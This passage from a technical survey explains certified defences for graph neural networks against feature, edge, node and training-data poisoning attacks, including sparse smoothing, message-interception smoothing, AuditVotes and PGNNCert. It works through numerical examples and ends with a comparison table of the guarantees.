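| 90% | 1 | 3 |
| 99% | 3 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 12 |

For attacks that mix additions and deletions, Bojchevski and colleagues group the noisy copies by how many of the attacked features the noise has flipped. This gives r_a + r_d + 1 groups, however large the graph is. They then assign the votes to these groups in the worst possible way.

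At the noise levels in the example, nodes in the GCN experiment withstood an average of 9.99 deletions or 3.38 additions. With a single flip probability of 0.1 for both deletions and additions, the highest that kept accuracy reasonable, both averages were 2.03. Like an average margin, these figures don't show how many nodes are safe at a particular budget.

Bojchevski and colleagues estimated the vote shares from a million noisy copies and allowed a 1% chance of error per node. If they certified all 2,995 nodes of Cora-ML, up to 30 certificates could be invalid on average. Certifying the test nodes took less than 25 minutes.

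### Certified accuracy of GCN and GCORN

Abbahaddou and colleagues used sparse smoothing to compare an ordinary GCN with GCORN on Cora. GCORN had higher certified accuracy at all the radii r_a and r_d they plotted.

This is stronger evidence of worst-case robustness than GCORN's accuracy under PGD, because a better attack can't overturn it. In smoothing, a higher certified accuracy means that more nodes get a correct label with a large share of the votes. A small increase in that share can matter a lot. In the worked example, going from 90% to 99% raises the limit from three deletions to seven.

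But the certificates apply to smoothed versions of the two networks, so they don't prove that GCORN is more robust when it predicts once, without noise. They also cover only a limited number of word changes across the whole graph, whereas the bound on expected vulnerability allows every node's features to change by ε.

### Attackers who control whole nodes

An attacker who rewrites a whole paper can easily change more words than sparse smoothing covers. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) certifies predictions against an attacker who can change every feature of a limited number of nodes at test time, but cannot change the edges.

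Their noise deletes each edge with probability p_d and masks all the features of each node with probability p_a. A controlled node can affect the target only if it is unmasked and at least one path to the target survives. Let Δ be the probability that this happens for at least one controlled node. The attack can change each label's share of the votes by at most Δ, so the prediction is safe if

top share − Δ > second share + Δ

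Suppose paper 3 in the earlier chain of three is the target of a two-layer network, with p_d = 0.5 and p_a = 0.6. Suppose also that the paper's top two labels get 80% and 15% of the votes.

| Attacker controls | Δ | Top share after attack, at least | Second share after attack, at most | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 0.5² × 0.4 = 0.10 | 70% | 25% | Yes |
| Paper 2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 60% | 35% | Yes |
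| Papers 1 and 2 | At most 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 | 52% | 43% | Yes |
| Paper 3 | 0.40 | 40% | 55% | No |

Distant nodes are less dangerous because their information must cross more edges. The calculation for papers 1 and 2 treats their paths as independent, but both use the edge between papers 2 and 3. This makes the result slightly pessimistic, and the exact value of Δ is 0.26.

No certificate is possible once Δ reaches one half, even if all votes agree. If the noise masks nodes but deletes no edges, certifying against an attacker who controls ten nodes requires a masking probability p_a above 0.93, so the network would receive the features of fewer than 7% of nodes at a time.

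Scholten and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees than earlier smoothing methods for graphs, and needed far fewer noisy copies. Computing the certificates for Cora-ML took 17 seconds. Removing some edges from the graph beforehand strengthened the certificates further, because it left fewer paths to the target, and accuracy stayed high.

### Repairing the graph after adding noise

Stronger noise allows larger certificates but makes the network less accurate. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AuditVotes*, try to recover the lost accuracy. Their method, which first appeared in 2025, certifies predictions against test-time changes to edges, but not to features.

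AuditVotes adds two steps to sparse smoothing. Before the network classifies a noisy graph, a rewiring step uses the node features to remove unlikely edges and add likely ones. After classification, a filter discards the network's low-confidence votes.

The certificate can still be valid when we discard votes, because we can treat "discarded" as an extra class that never wins. Suppose a label gets 60% of the votes and its rival gets 40%, but most of the rival's votes have low confidence. If the filter discards 35 points of the rival's share, the comparison becomes 60% against 5%. We then have to prove that an attack can't close this larger gap, even by changing which votes the filter discards.

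On CiteSeer, certified accuracy against 20 added edges rose from 14.7% to 72.6%, and the running time increased by less than 1%. The gain is large partly because the baseline was weak. Plain smoothing also had a clean accuracy of 14.7%, about what a classifier would achieve by always predicting the same one of the six classes. The noise had probably destroyed so much of the graph that the predictions were stable but useless. A stricter baseline would be a network that ignores the edges, since no edge attack can change its predictions.

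The rewiring may also make feature attacks more effective, because an attacker who changes a node's features can influence both the node's own input and the choice of its neighbours. GNNGuard, which relies on feature similarity, showed a comparable weakness when Lei and colleagues tested it on rewritten texts.

### Attacks on the training data

None of these certificates covers poisoning, whose effect on a network's predictions is hard to bound directly. Voting certificates avoid this problem by training many classifiers on separate parts of the data, so each change to the data affects only a few of them.

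Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, cover changes to edges, nodes and features in the training data. One version of their method, PGNNCert, uses a fixed hash function to assign each edge to one of S subgraphs. It trains one classifier on each subgraph and takes a majority vote. If the top class has n₁ votes and the next has n₂, the prediction stays the same as long as the number of altered classifiers is at most

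(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down

with a small adjustment for ties. Suppose 60 classifiers give 45 votes to one class and 12 to the next. The prediction then survives changes to any 16 classifiers, so an attacker can add or delete 16 edges without changing it. Rewriting a node's features counts as one change for each of its edges. If every paper has six links, the certificate covers two rewritten papers but not three.

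This count can be wrong for node classification because every subgraph keeps the features of every node, including the labelled ones used in training. Changing the features of a labelled paper could alter all 60 classifiers, even if the paper has only one link. The guarantee for feature changes holds only if the altered nodes are unlabelled.

The guarantee requires training S networks. It has no sampling error, provided training on the same data always produces the same weights. Li and colleagues report that PGNNCert outperformed earlier certified defences against injected nodes and altered edges.

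However, splitting a sparse graph can leave each classifier with too little information. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, found that splitting Cora-ML into more than 50 parts left almost no connections within each part. The networks then performed like ones that ignore edges, and such networks are already immune to edge attacks. PGNNCert's edge-based version probably has the same problem on citation networks.

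Splitting the labels also lowers accuracy. With 281 parts, each classifier had an average of four labelled papers for seven classes. Even with 80 parts, clean accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a GCN trained on all the labels. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so 80 parts could certify at most about 40%. Using fewer parts would only partly help, because k classifiers can never tolerate more than k/2 changes. CIFAR-10, by contrast, has enough training images for 1,000 parts, and the same approach certifies 50% accuracy there against 392 changed labels.

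Gosch and colleagues enrich each part with extra labels and edges. They spread the available labels along the edges, train a network and keep its most confident predictions as labels, and use a link-prediction model to add likely edges. The extra data for each part come from that part and the features alone, so changing one label or edge still affects only one classifier. The enrichment improved the certificates on several datasets and kept clean accuracy high.

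Their guarantee covers labels and edges but assumes the attacker can't change the features. Every classifier trains on the features, and the hash function uses them to assign labels and edges to parts, so a single feature change could affect many classifiers.

### The guarantees side by side

The table compares these certificates with the Lipschitz condition and the sampled estimate of vulnerability. The error column gives the chance that a guarantee is invalid because of sampling.

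| Method | What it proves | Against whom | Probability of error | For how many nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition | The node's label stays the same | A test-time attacker who moves every node's features by up to ε | None | Each node with a large enough logit gap |
| Sampled vulnerability | Nothing about any label; it estimates how often the output moves by more than τ | Random noise | Standard error of up to 5 points with 100 draws | One figure for the whole graph |
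| Convex relaxation | The node's label stays the same | A test-time attacker who flips up to Q features, with at most q per node | None | 91% of Cora-ML at Q = 12 after robust training |
| Sparse smoothing | The smoothed label stays the same | A test-time attacker who adds up to r_a features and deletes up to r_d | At most 1% per node in the experiments | Each node with a large enough share of votes |
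| Message-interception smoothing | The smoothed label stays the same | A test-time attacker who controls all the features of a few nodes | At most a chosen α per node | Each node whose vote gap exceeds 2Δ |
| AuditVotes | The smoothed label stays the same | A test-time attacker who adds or deletes edges | At most a chosen α per node | 72.6% of CiteSeer test nodes, correct and certified against 20 added edges |
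| PGNNCert | The majority vote stays the same | An attacker who changes edges, nodes or features in the training data | None, if training is deterministic | Each node with a large enough vote gap, if the altered nodes are unlabelled |
| Voting with extra labels and edges | The majority vote stays the same | An attacker who changes labels or edges in the training data | None, if training is deterministic | Each node with a large enough vote gap |
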